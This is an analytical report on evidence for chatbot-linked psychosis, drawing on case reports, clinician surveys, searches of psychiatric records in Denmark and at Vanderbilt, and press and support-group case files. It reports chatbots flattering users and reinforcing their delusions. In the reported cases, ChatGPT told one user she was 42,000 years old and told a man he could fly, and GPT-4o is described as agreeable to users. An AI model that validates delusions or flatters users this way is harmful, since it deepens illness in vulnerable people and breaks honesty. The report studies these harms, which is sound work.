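When drug safety staff assess a report, they ask whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug and fell ill again after restarting it. Ms. A's history looks like a test of this kind, because she recovered in hospital, went back to ChatGPT and relapsed three months later. But several other things changed at about the same time:

| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Relapse |
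|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Intense use of GPT-4o | Use not reported | Extensive use, now of GPT-5 |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic drug | None | Started | Stopped |
| Sleep | Very little | Medication available for sleep | Little, because of air travel |

Any of these could have contributed, and so could Ms. A's lifelong tendency towards "magical thinking". Her relapse is also some evidence that the chatbot was not the cause, because she found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate" and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that the chatbot's role may have been more coincidental than causal.

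This was a fairly quick report. Ms. A relapsed after the switch to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so her first admission was probably in May 2025 or later. The paper appeared in the journal's October–December issue, at most about eight months after that admission.

### A student with mania

A second case has fewer alternative explanations. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and later for deeply personal subjects. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement, that he had found a way to predict the stock market, and that this would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. He contacted several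 politicians about it.

Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness. He had no history of drug use, and a physical examination found nothing wrong. He went into hospital voluntarily, but staff then gave him sedatives against his will. The mania and delusions faded gradually after he left. Seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

This case rules out more alternative explanations than the UCSF report could, since there was no stimulant, earlier diagnosis or known family risk. It still cannot show what would have happened without ChatGPT, because a first episode of mania often comes in a person's twenties. Mania also makes people talkative and restless, so some of the intense use may have been an early symptom. The good recovery makes a lasting psychotic illness less likely, but bipolar disorder remains possible, since people who have it can stay well for years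 between episodes.

Munkholm and Østergaard write in their abstract that ChatGPT consistently "consolidated" the false beliefs. They do not say there whether they read the conversations or relied on the patient's account. Dated logs would also help show whether his delusions escalated during the few days in April 2025 when the faulty GPT-4o update was live.

Østergaard had also predicted this kind of case. In his 2025 editorial he suggested that chatbots might worsen mania by reinforcing a user's elevated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts, fuelling hypersexuality and disrupting sleep. He tested this by posing as a mildly manic user, and ChatGPT wrote him a pitch for an "astro-crypto" company whose tokens responded to the positions of the planets. He admits that he ran this single conversation to prove a point and may have led the chatbot on. The exchange makes the mechanism more believable,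 but the student's logs are also needed because a psychiatrist who has already proposed a harm is more likely to recognise it in a patient.

The preprint appeared on August 18, 2026, roughly 16 months after the tariffs. Follow-up of the patient took at least seven of those months. The delay made the report more informative about recovery but less useful as a warning, because OpenAI had long since replaced the model that was ChatGPT's default in April 2025.

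### Adding up the published cases

The cases in later reports vary widely. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to a London emergency department with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a cold, a slight fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, so doctors had to investigate extensively for infection and other physical illnesses that can cause similar symptoms.

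*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he started treatment. Six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. If the chatbot harmed him, it did so by hindering his recovery. A case definition that required psychosis to begin during chatbot use would exclude him, and probably many other patients whose existing illness a chatbot made worse.

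Journals publish only a small part of what clinicians see. *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* (Schechner and Jargon, 2025) reported that psychiatrists had seen or reviewed the files of dozens of patients in nine months. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at UCSF, had treated 12 in hospital. At about the same time, Pierre and colleagues knew of only one earlier report in the psychiatric literature, about a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. That patient was poisoned, which is a different harm from a conversation that reinforces a delusion.

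A journal also has more reason to publish a strange new case than the twentieth similar one, although the twentieth matters as much as the first for surveillance. The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to the number of patients, and counting published cases can also overstate it. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026), a review, includes two numbered "cases" that are not patients: Case 21 is an expert commentary and Case 22 is a review of other literature.

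### What surveys of clinicians measure

Asking many clinicians at once is faster than waiting for journals to publish. In January 2026, Jennifer Valentino-DeVries and Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported on the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. More than 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots* (2026), a summary of the article. Many also mentioned benefits, such as help with understanding a diagnosis.

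The *Times* canvass is evidence that clinicians in many places were seeing something similar, which is most of what a signal requires. The 30% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of all clinicians who have seen such an emergency, because the *Times* did not draw a random sample and a therapist with an alarming story has more reason to talk to a reporter than one without.

In Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026), a forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated in a year for violent felony charges. Her account is unusual in giving a denominator, but it is a small one. Even if those 30 people were a random sample of such defendants, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. The figure also can't be used to estimate the risk to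 chatbot users, because hardly any of them face such charges.

Another account concerns a healthcare professional on ADHD medication who became convinced, after two nights with a chatbot, that her dead brother was communicating with her. She is almost certainly Ms. A. Adding the *Times* accounts to the published case reports would therefore count her twice, and adding Sakata's 12 patients might count her a third time. Drug regulators look for such duplicates, but they have the individual reports to compare.

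The American Psychological Association invited a random sample of more than 19,700 practising psychologists to answer questions online between April 9 and 26, 2026, and 1,242 did so, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). Of these, 77% had patients who discussed using AI. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said patients were developing "distorted thinking or delusions", according to the association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* (2026). More of this group reported benefits, with 68% saying patients felt supported or validated and 41% saying patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills.

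The 15% is a share of psychologists, and the share of patients must be much smaller. A psychologist belongs to the 15% if even one of her patients is affected. Suppose each psychologist in the group has 20 patients who talk to chatbots, that each patient has the same independent chance $p$ of developing such thinking, and that she always notices. Then

$$1 - (1 - p)^{20} = 0.15$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.8%, or one patient in 120. With five such patients per psychologist it would be 3.2%, and with fifty about 0.3%. The survey result fits all of these.

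The 15% is a share of the psychologists with chatbot-using patients, not of all who answered. If that group made up 77% of respondents, then about 12% of respondents, or some 140 people, had seen an affected patient. If none of the 94% of invitees who did not complete the survey had seen one, the share among everyone invited would be only 0.7%.

Psychologists use "distorted thinking", the original wording, for common habits such as always expecting the worst, which are very different from psychosis. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reported the same 15% as "delusional thinking", which makes the finding sound more serious. The association also found that 97% of psychologists thought chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs. This figure measures opinions about what could happen, but it could easily be mistaken for a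 count of actual cases.

The Society of Digital Psychiatry surveyed its members in January and February 2026 and received 97 submissions. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (2026) gives the question as whether respondents had treated cases where AI or chatbots had "influenced" a patient's beliefs or symptoms. Of the 93 who answered it, 31 said yes. The accompanying summary describes the result as a third of professionals having met patients who use AI for mental health, which is a much weaker claim, and it includes patients known only through a close colleague. Two members could also have been thinking of the same patient, and the influence on symptoms could have been beneficial.

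In October 2026 the British Psychological Society reported that 76% of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists said AI was negatively affecting clients' wellbeing (Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). The difference between this figure and April's 15% is not evidence that the harm grew, because wellbeing is a far broader category than delusions and the two societies surveyed different people in different countries.

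The American Psychiatric Association surveyed more than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada between January 10 and February 1, 2026. *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) reports on psychiatrists' own use of AI and their opinions about it. Half of the respondents expected AI to make society's mental health worse. The association gives no count of patients harmed by chatbots, although psychiatrists are the clinicians most likely to treat psychosis in hospital.

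### Whom clinicians miss, and where they can report

All these sources depend on a patient reaching a clinician. They miss people who become deluded and never seek help, and most people who kill themselves before anyone connects their state of mind to a chatbot. Published case reports cover an even narrower group. Østergaard wants clinicians to obtain the patient's consent, and patients who have recovered are more likely to give it than those who still believe what the chatbot told them. Ms. A and the student both recovered, which may not be typical.

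Patients in treatment can also go unrecognised. A 2026 paper in *JAMA Psychiatry* urged therapists to ask patients about their use of AI, according to InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*. This suggests that most therapists don't already ask, though nobody appears to have measured how many do. The London girl's doctors learned about her chats because her parents took her phone away, which is unlikely to happen to an adult who lives alone.

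Some of the survey answers may reflect stimulated reporting. The *Times* published its canvass on January 26, 2026, while the American Psychiatric Association's survey was still open and during the Society of Digital Psychiatry's two-month survey. Pierre and colleagues suggest that some of the media attention may reflect a moral panic.

A clinician who recognises a case seems to have no permanent portal for reporting it, as Britain's Yellow Card scheme provides for medicines. She can write a case report, which requires the patient's consent and months of work, or talk to a journalist, or wait for a survey. Some members of the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked for practical systems of safety monitoring. Even a short form could record the product, the dates of use, the patient's sleep, drugs and earlier diagnoses, and whether anyone had read the chats. These details made the UCSF report useful.

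So far, clinicians who suspected a pattern have had to investigate it themselves. A psychologist at Vanderbilt told the *Times* about seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI, and clinicians there then searched the hospital's records. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search in Denmark, where Østergaard's group examined the records of nearly 54,000 patients.

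## Searches of psychiatric records

Hospitals hold records on far more patients than psychiatrists will ever describe in case reports, and researchers can search these records without waiting for a report. Coded records are the easiest to use. Staff enter each diagnosis as a code from a standard list, so an analyst can count cases of psychosis among hundreds of thousands of people without reading their notes. The Vaccine Safety Datalink relies on such codes to match vaccination records to later illnesses.

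Psychosis has diagnosis codes, but no diagnosis code records that a patient was using a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is a descriptive term and not an established diagnosis, so there is no code for the combination either. Pierre and colleagues report that Ms. A, the UCSF patient, was discharged with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis". A coded register would include that diagnosis but nothing about ChatGPT. Counting everyone with the same diagnosis would not help much, because doctors give it to many patients whose illness they cannot yet classify.

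Any mention of a chatbot in a psychiatric record will be in the notes that clinicians type, so researchers search those notes. They choose words that a note about a chatbot would probably contain and retrieve every note with at least one of them. Two people then separately read each retrieved note and judge whether it meets a written case definition. If they disagree, they discuss the note or ask a third person to decide.

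### 10.7 million Danish notes

For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region, which provide hospital, outpatient and emergency care to a population of about 1.4 million. Between September 1, 2022, and June 12, 2025, 53,974 patients had at least one contact with the services, and staff wrote 10,712,856 notes about them. Østergaard's group had already used the same method to study how the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine affected psychiatric patients.

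The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, which they got from ChatGPT. Some variants, such as "Chat GTP", are obvious misspellings, but others, such as "chatbox", could also match notes about something else, which is one reason people have to read the results. The team left out the names of other chatbots because ChatGPT dominated the market and they had the impression that Danes had begun to use its name for chatbots in general.

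The 22 terms turned up 181 notes, or about one in 59,000, from 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read all of them, looking for patients whose chatbot use "potentially contributes to psychopathology". Their instructions gave examples, such as a chatbot that fed a delusion or stimulated mania, or a patient who asked one about suicide methods. They settled on 38 patients:

| Main problem | Patients |
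|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidality or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorder | 5 |
| Seven other categories, including mania, depression and compulsions | 16 in total, fewer than 5 in each |

The last row is vague because the team could not publish smaller numbers or describe individual cases without risking identifying someone. This makes surveillance harder, because a rare harm starts with small numbers. If Denmark's other four regions ran the same search, the pooled counts might be large enough to publish.

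The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or relieving loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. Clinicians have much more reason to record that a patient with an eating disorder is counting calories with ChatGPT than that another patient asked it for directions. Dividing 38 by 126 therefore doesn't show that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them.

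In Aarhus University's announcement, Østergaard called the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because the search could find only what staff had written down. It probably missed many patients whose symptoms worsened alongside their chatbot use. But the team say the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, and some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot. The number of patients whom chatbots harmed could therefore be higher or lower than 38.

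The search corrected one weakness of case reports. The region's legal office waived the need for consent, so the 38 patients can include people who would never have agreed to an article about themselves.

### 28 cases at Vanderbilt

Bergson and colleagues started with more patients and used a narrower definition. They searched for AI terms, including "AI" itself, in the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 1, 2022, and April 15, 2026. According to the abstract of the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they discarded records that were not about AI and those whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. A patient who became suicidal after talking to a chatbot but was not psychotic would therefore not count as a case.

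That left 73 patients aged 17 to 81, about two thirds of them men. The raters judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28, or 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care. Another 17 had used chatbots neutrally. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Some of these patients may have used a chatbot without telling anybody, but AI is now so prominent in the news that a person with psychosis can become afraid of it without ever talking to it.

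Of the 28 patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI without documented use. Лищук (2026) reports p-values of 0.006 and 0.03 for these comparisons in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, an article on the Russian science site N + 1. The patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were also younger, and more of them had the same "unspecified psychosis" diagnosis as Ms. A. They did not differ significantly from the others in earlier psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts.

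The 61% is weak evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, because the team rated the chatbot as a catalyst for new symptoms in only three cases. They judged it to be an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, and a co-author of the delusion in one. At least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients were therefore outside the catalyst group. On the raters' reading, psychosis was already developing in most of these patients when the chatbot made it worse.

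Julia Sheffield, a psychologist who worked on the study, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That is plausible, but the way doctors take a history could produce the same pattern. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, doctors want to know what changed in the preceding weeks, and they often ask the family too. A patient on a fifth admission with a long-standing diagnosis may not get those questions, so their chatbot use is less likely to be recorded. The comparison groups only partly deal with this, because all 73 patients were included on the basis of notes that mention AI.

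The results also depend on a rating system that is not clinically validated, and the study covers a single medical centre. Psychiatric News lists both as limitations. A few enthusiastic clinicians could have a large effect on the total. If the seven patients whom a Vanderbilt psychologist described to *The New York Times* are all among the 28, a quarter of the cases came from one clinician's practice.

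### Why the Danish rate is five times higher

The Danish search found possible harm in 0.070% of patients and the Vanderbilt search in 0.013%. Most of this gap comes from the case definitions, because the Danish figure includes suicidality, eating disorders and every other kind of psychiatric problem:

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
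| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Search terms | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings | AI terms generally |
| All cases | 38 (0.070%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Cases with delusions or other psychosis | 11 (0.020%) | 28 (0.013%) |

Counting only the delusion cases from Denmark reduces the ratio from more than five to about 1.6, a difference that could still be due to chance. Denmark contributed a fifth of the patients in the two studies combined, so it would be expected to have about 8 of the 39 cases if the underlying rates were equal. It has 11, and chance alone would produce 11 or more about one time in seven.

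Two other differences between the studies should have made Vanderbilt's rate higher than Denmark's, though some differences would have had the opposite effect. Vanderbilt's search ran ten months longer, into a period when more people used chatbots and more doctors had heard of the problem. It also covered more terms. ChatGPT was the matching keyword for only 15 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, so a search limited to the Danish terms might have missed many of the other 13.

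On the other hand, the Danish researchers had much more text to search for each patient, with nearly 200 notes per person, whereas the Vanderbilt patients averaged fewer than three encounters each. An encounter can produce several notes, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a longer file is more likely to mention a chatbot. The patients may also have differed. Everyone in the Danish study had been in contact with a specialist psychiatric service, while "mental health care" at a large American medical centre may include many people with milder problems.

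The treatment of borderline cases matters just as much. If the Vanderbilt raters had also counted the 28 patients with delusions about AI and no documented chatbot use, their rate would have doubled to 0.026%, above the Danish figure. The two studies' rates are therefore reasonably consistent, with clinicians' notes describing chatbot-linked delusions in one or two of every 10,000 patients. The studies' other results also differ very little, as far as so few cases allow a comparison.

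### How much chatbot use reaches the notes

Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot. Surveys suggest that far more people use chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys in which 24% of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health, and an estimate that 8% of British adults use AI weekly for "emotional purposes".

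If the British figure applied to the Danish patients, about 4,300 of them would have been using AI for emotional purposes, and the 126 with a mention in their notes would be 3% of that group. With the American figure, the group would be about 13,000 patients, and the 126 would be about 1% of it.

These estimates are crude because the surveys covered other countries and some of the Danish patients had their last appointment before ChatGPT existed. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, notes that estimates for clinical populations are largely absent. But even a large error would not change the conclusion. If the share of Danish patients who used chatbots for their mental health was a tenth of the American figure, the notes would still mention only about one user in ten.

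There is also little reason to think that people prone to psychosis avoid chatbots. In the survey *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, respondents at elevated risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but they were more likely to use it intensively, for example several times a day or for more than half an hour daily (odds ratios between 1.7 and 2.6). Because the survey was conducted at a single point in time, it can't show whether the heavy use came before or after the symptoms.

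Poor recording of exposure is a bigger problem than a low count of cases. To find out whether chatbot users fare worse, researchers would compare them with non-users in the same hospital. In the Danish data, the 53,848 patients whose records don't mention chatbots include thousands whom nobody asked, so they can't be treated as non-users. Comparing them with the 126 patients whose records do mention chatbots would mostly show what prompts a clinician to write about chatbots.

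The remedy is to ask every patient about AI use. Sheffield wants psychiatrists to assess how much and how their patients use AI, and to check again regularly. If a hospital put those questions on its admission form, it would have a record of exposure for both ill and less ill patients. But the count of cases would jump in the month the form was introduced, so it could not be compared with earlier months. Patients' answers could also be incomplete. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients reveal that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it, which may be the more important information.

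### Did GPT-4o increase the number of cases?

Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for agreeing with its users. The researchers point out the coincidence in timing, but the study also covered more time after the release (about 23 months) than before it (about 17 months). If cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have fallen in the later period.

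But ChatGPT went from no users in November 2022 to 700 million in July 2025, so nobody should expect an even spread. Suppose that the number of users grew in a straight line from launch and that the risk per user never changed. The total exposure up to a given month then grows with the square of the time since launch, and the share of cases expected after GPT-4o's release is

$$1 - \left(\frac{17}{40}\right)^2 \approx 0.82$$

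which is 23 of the 28. The team found 24. Actual use probably grew faster in the later period than this assumes, since daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans rose almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025. A steeper curve would put even more of the expected cases after the release.

The timing also does not rule out an increased risk from GPT-4o. If the new model had doubled the risk per user, the same calculation would predict 25 cases after its release instead of 23, a difference too small to detect in a study with 28 cases.

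Clinicians were also paying more attention by then. The Danish team found that mentions of chatbots in the notes increased over time, and Østergaard thinks this was partly because staff had become more familiar with them. Newton reported that British practitioners in the October 2026 survey saw a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support. Either more use or more therapists asking about it would produce that result.

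Several comparisons would test the GPT-4o theory better than a before-and-after count. The 17 neutral users at Vanderbilt can serve as a control group. If most of their mentions also came after May 2024, the increase probably reflects chatbot use and note-taking in general. Researchers could also compare patients known to have used ChatGPT with those who used something else, whom a change to GPT-4o should not have affected. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so for about eight months of the later period, a patient on ChatGPT may well have been using a different model.

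### Four cases before anyone looked

Both teams worked quickly by the standards of medical research. The Danish data ended in June 2025, a preprint followed in November, and the journal version was out by February 2026, when Petrova (2026) reported on it in *AI and mental health*. The Vanderbilt data ended in April 2026, the preprint appeared in June, and the *JAMA Psychiatry* article appeared in October. Preprint readers therefore had the main Vanderbilt results about two months after the data ended, instead of six.

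These intervals are measured from the end of the data, but the earliest cases had been in the files for much longer. Four of the Vanderbilt patients presented before or around GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Four similar cases are enough for a signal, and these were in one hospital's records about two years before the preprint and roughly a year before the complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update. However, the raters who recognised these cases knew what they were looking for. A reader in early 2024 might have taken them for ordinary delusions about technology.

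Still, someone could have searched the records sooner, since Østergaard had published his warning in August 2023 and a search on the Danish model takes little work. The 181 notes amount to about 16 per quarter, which two people could read in a day. But unlike the Vaccine Safety Datalink, neither hospital searched routinely, and each team looked only after its members had begun to suspect a problem.

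A hospital that began checking its records every quarter would struggle to decide when to raise an alarm, because it would lack the expected number of cases that vaccine analysts use as a baseline. Nobody knows how many patients' notes would link their delusions to a chatbot even if the chatbot were harmless, and that number would rise as more people used it. The team would have to rely on reading the cases, as drug safety staff do with spontaneous reports.

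### Other searches and the missing study of admissions

A third record search is under way at South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust. The trust lists the project, *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, under Hamilton Morrin, the psychiatrist who co-wrote the report on the man with substance-induced mania. His team will use anonymised notes to find out how often chatbots come up, which patients use them and for what. They also plan to read some psychosis patients' records for signs that a chatbot brought on symptoms or made them worse. The trust has not posted any results with the project. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' treatment records with their chats, according to UCSF.

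Software could eventually do more of the reading. In a review of automated text analysis for psychiatric notes, Rao et al. (2026) expect large language models to take over complex steps without special training for each task. A model could read all 10.7 million Danish notes and pick out a patient who "talks all night to her virtual boyfriend", a description that none of the 22 search terms would catch. Rao et al. also warn that such tools need to work better across institutions and to protect privacy. Most chatbot use never gets into the notes, though, and these tools would not solve that larger problem.

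Admissions for psychosis could avoid that problem, because hospitals record them whether or not anyone asks about chatbots. No published study appears to have tested whether these admissions have risen since ChatGPT's launch. The best available evidence is individual clinicians' impressions. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, read about "AI psychosis" in the news and expected a wave of patients. In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he says what his colleagues see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics "seems very different" from the press coverage.

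His experience is compatible with Vanderbilt's. A rate of 0.013% is one patient in about 7,700, so a psychiatrist who sees 300 new patients a year would see one such case about every 26 years. If the notes recorded only a tenth of the real cases, she would see one about every two and a half years.

A real harm might not produce a noticeable rise in admission statistics. At NIMH's estimate of 15 to 100 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, Central Denmark should have between 210 and 1,400 new cases annually. Chance alone would typically change those totals by about 14 and 37, respectively, from one year to the next. The Danish search found 11 patients with delusions in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, or between four and five a year. If the real number were ten times higher, and none of these people would have become ill otherwise, there would be about 44 additional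 cases a year. That increase would stand out clearly against 210 cases, but would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation against 1,400.

If the Vanderbilt raters were right that chatbots mainly amplify existing symptoms, most of these patients would probably have been ill anyway. Investigators would then do better to look at how long patients stay in hospital and how soon they return. The coded records include those figures too, but changes in bed numbers and discharge policy also affect them.

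## Cases collected by journalists, support groups and incident databases

Reporters began collecting cases of psychosis linked to chatbots about six months before the Danish team released the results of its search of psychiatric records. In early May 2025, *Rolling Stone* published "People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies", by Miles Klee. Jones (2025), an essay on a university website, had cited the article by May 7.

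Klee later discussed his reporting on the KQED podcast *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*. One of his sources was a woman he calls Kat, whose husband started using a chatbot around 2023, at first to write messages to her. Within weeks she hardly recognised him. He came to believe that he could save the universe, and when they last met he made her switch off her phone because he thought somebody was spying on him. Her story appeared in print perhaps two years after he started using the chatbot.

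The New York Times (2025) published an investigation on June 13 that included the case of a Manhattan accountant whom ChatGPT had convinced that he was living in a computer simulation. By January 26, 2026, Times reporters had documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbot conversations, according to *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*. Psychological crises include more than psychosis, so this count isn't comparable with Vanderbilt's 28 patients. It may also overlap with the emergencies that therapists and psychiatrists described to the same reporters.

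### How reporters find and check cases

Many cases come from relatives. A woman in Missouri wrote to Klee about her husband, who had concluded from his talks with ChatGPT that an approaching storm was the apocalypse. He drove off to save people and disappeared. Searchers found his car months later but never found him. His case would not have appeared in a psychiatrist's case report because he never saw one.

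Reporters also find cases in forum posts. Belshaw, in *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"*, notes that the *Rolling Stone* story drew heavily on posts in Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Other users write to reporters directly. On the podcast *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis*, the host said that nearly every technology reporter had seen an increase over the past year in messages from people announcing a grand or disturbing discovery they had made with ChatGPT.

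Some of those people wrote because ChatGPT told them to. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* reports that the chatbot repeatedly advised users in distress to email Kashmir Hill of the *Times*, whom it called "empathetic" and "grounded". If OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from doing this, Hill would get fewer emails even if just as many people were losing touch with reality.

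*The Wall Street Journal* found some of its material without waiting for people to write in. According to Online News Association's *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, Jargon interviewed people who had been through such episodes and in July 2025 profiled Jacob Irwin, a young autistic man who was hospitalised with psychosis after ChatGPT led him to believe he had made a scientific breakthrough. Schechner heard that search engines might have indexed a huge number of ChatGPT conversations. He and a data reporter, Sam Kessler, collected them and published their findings in early August. This was closer to a record search than to ordinary reporting, because it did not depend on users realising that anything was wrong. But it could cover only chats on the public web.

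Reporters ask for documents to check a case. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) uses transcripts that the user, a 53-year-old Californian called Small, chose to share. The chatbot told her that she was 42,000 years old. She thought this was crazy, but the chatbot kept insisting, and after a while the idea began "to feel real". Transcripts can show whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea, and which of them kept it going. Hospital records can confirm an admission and its date, and interviews with the family can establish what the person was like beforehand.

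All of this evidence is selective. Users decide which chats to hand over, and a wife who blames the chatbot may not know what drugs her husband was taking. The UCSF psychiatrists could list Ms. A's stimulant, lack of sleep and earlier diagnoses because they had treated her, but reporters rarely have such a complete history.

A well-documented case can also appear in several sources. The Manhattan accountant appears again in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a digest of press cases. He is almost certainly also the man in Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025) whom a chatbot told he could fly off tall buildings, so a careless reader could count him three times. For that commentary, the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student, Ms Ramos, searched academic databases and news media from November 2024 to July 2025. They knew of no systematic monitoring of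 chatbot harms, so they relied largely on journalism, and seven of their 23 references are to a single news site, Futurism. They add that when the man confronted the chatbot, it said it had manipulated him and 12 others. Nothing suggests that those 12 people exist, but a careless reader could count 13 cases.

### The Human Line Project

The largest known file of individual cases belongs to a support group, the Human Line Project. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, founded it at the end of March 2025, about five weeks before the *Rolling Stone* story. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) describes how it began. A relative of Brisson's with no history of mental illness told the family he had built a sentient AI that could love. Police found him at home, apparently after days without food or sleep, and took him to a psychiatric hospital.

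Brisson wrote two questionnaires and sent them to more than 100 people who had posted about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of them reported a hospital stay or a death. These replies don't establish how often such delusions end so badly. If none of the others he contacted had a similar story, the share would fall from 60% to below 6%, and everyone he contacted had already found the experience serious enough to post about.

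The group now has about 15 employees and volunteers, who still search Reddit and other forums and send out questionnaires. The questionnaires cover whether the person has lost a job or been hospitalised, whether they believe the AI is conscious, and how their behaviour has changed. Friends and relatives can answer on the person's behalf. Other people find the group through the press. One of its moderators, James, got in touch after reading a *Times* article, according to Michigan Public (2026).

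The group's published figures measure different things. Patriquin reported more than 240 documented cases in November 2025. In January 2026, Michigan Public reported about 200 members, including friends and family. By March, Brisson was citing 350 submitted cases, according to the Futurism article *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026). At about the same time, The Logic wrote that the group had helped 357 people since its founding. These are the latest figures available, and none of them is a count of diagnosed patients.

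If the 240 and the 350 are counts of roughly the same thing, the group gained about 30 cases a month from April to November 2025 and about 29 a month from then until March. The steady rate is a little surprising, because publicity grew over that year and seven people sued OpenAI in November. The rate may depend more on how many questionnaires 15 people can handle than on how many users are harmed.

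Brisson wants to force AI companies to change their products, and the group connects people with lawyers and reporters as well as counsellors. Many of the same people therefore appear in other sources, though this does not make the group's cases false. Allan Brooks, an Ontario man, became convinced over three weeks in May 2025 that he had created an equation that could bring down the world's financial systems. Brisson found him on Reddit and sent him a questionnaire. Brooks is now suing OpenAI. He also became the group's first employee, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes him triaging new members and moderating meetings. He has therefore appeared in a forum, a case file, a lawsuit and the news. Human Line also referred 12 of the 19 people whose chat logs Stanford researchers analysed, so that study and the group's file are not independent evidence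 either.

### What an incident database contains

An incident database is a public catalogue of harms from AI, compiled mostly from news reports. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group them by event. In October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a more automated catalogue, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

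On February 23, 2026, the OECD monitor logged news coverage of the Danish record search as an "incident", under the heading *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*. The Danish notes ended in June 2025, so any harm they described was at least eight months old, and some of it could have been more than two years old. A graph of the monitor's entries would show one new incident in February 2026 rather than 38 patients with possible harm spread over the preceding years.

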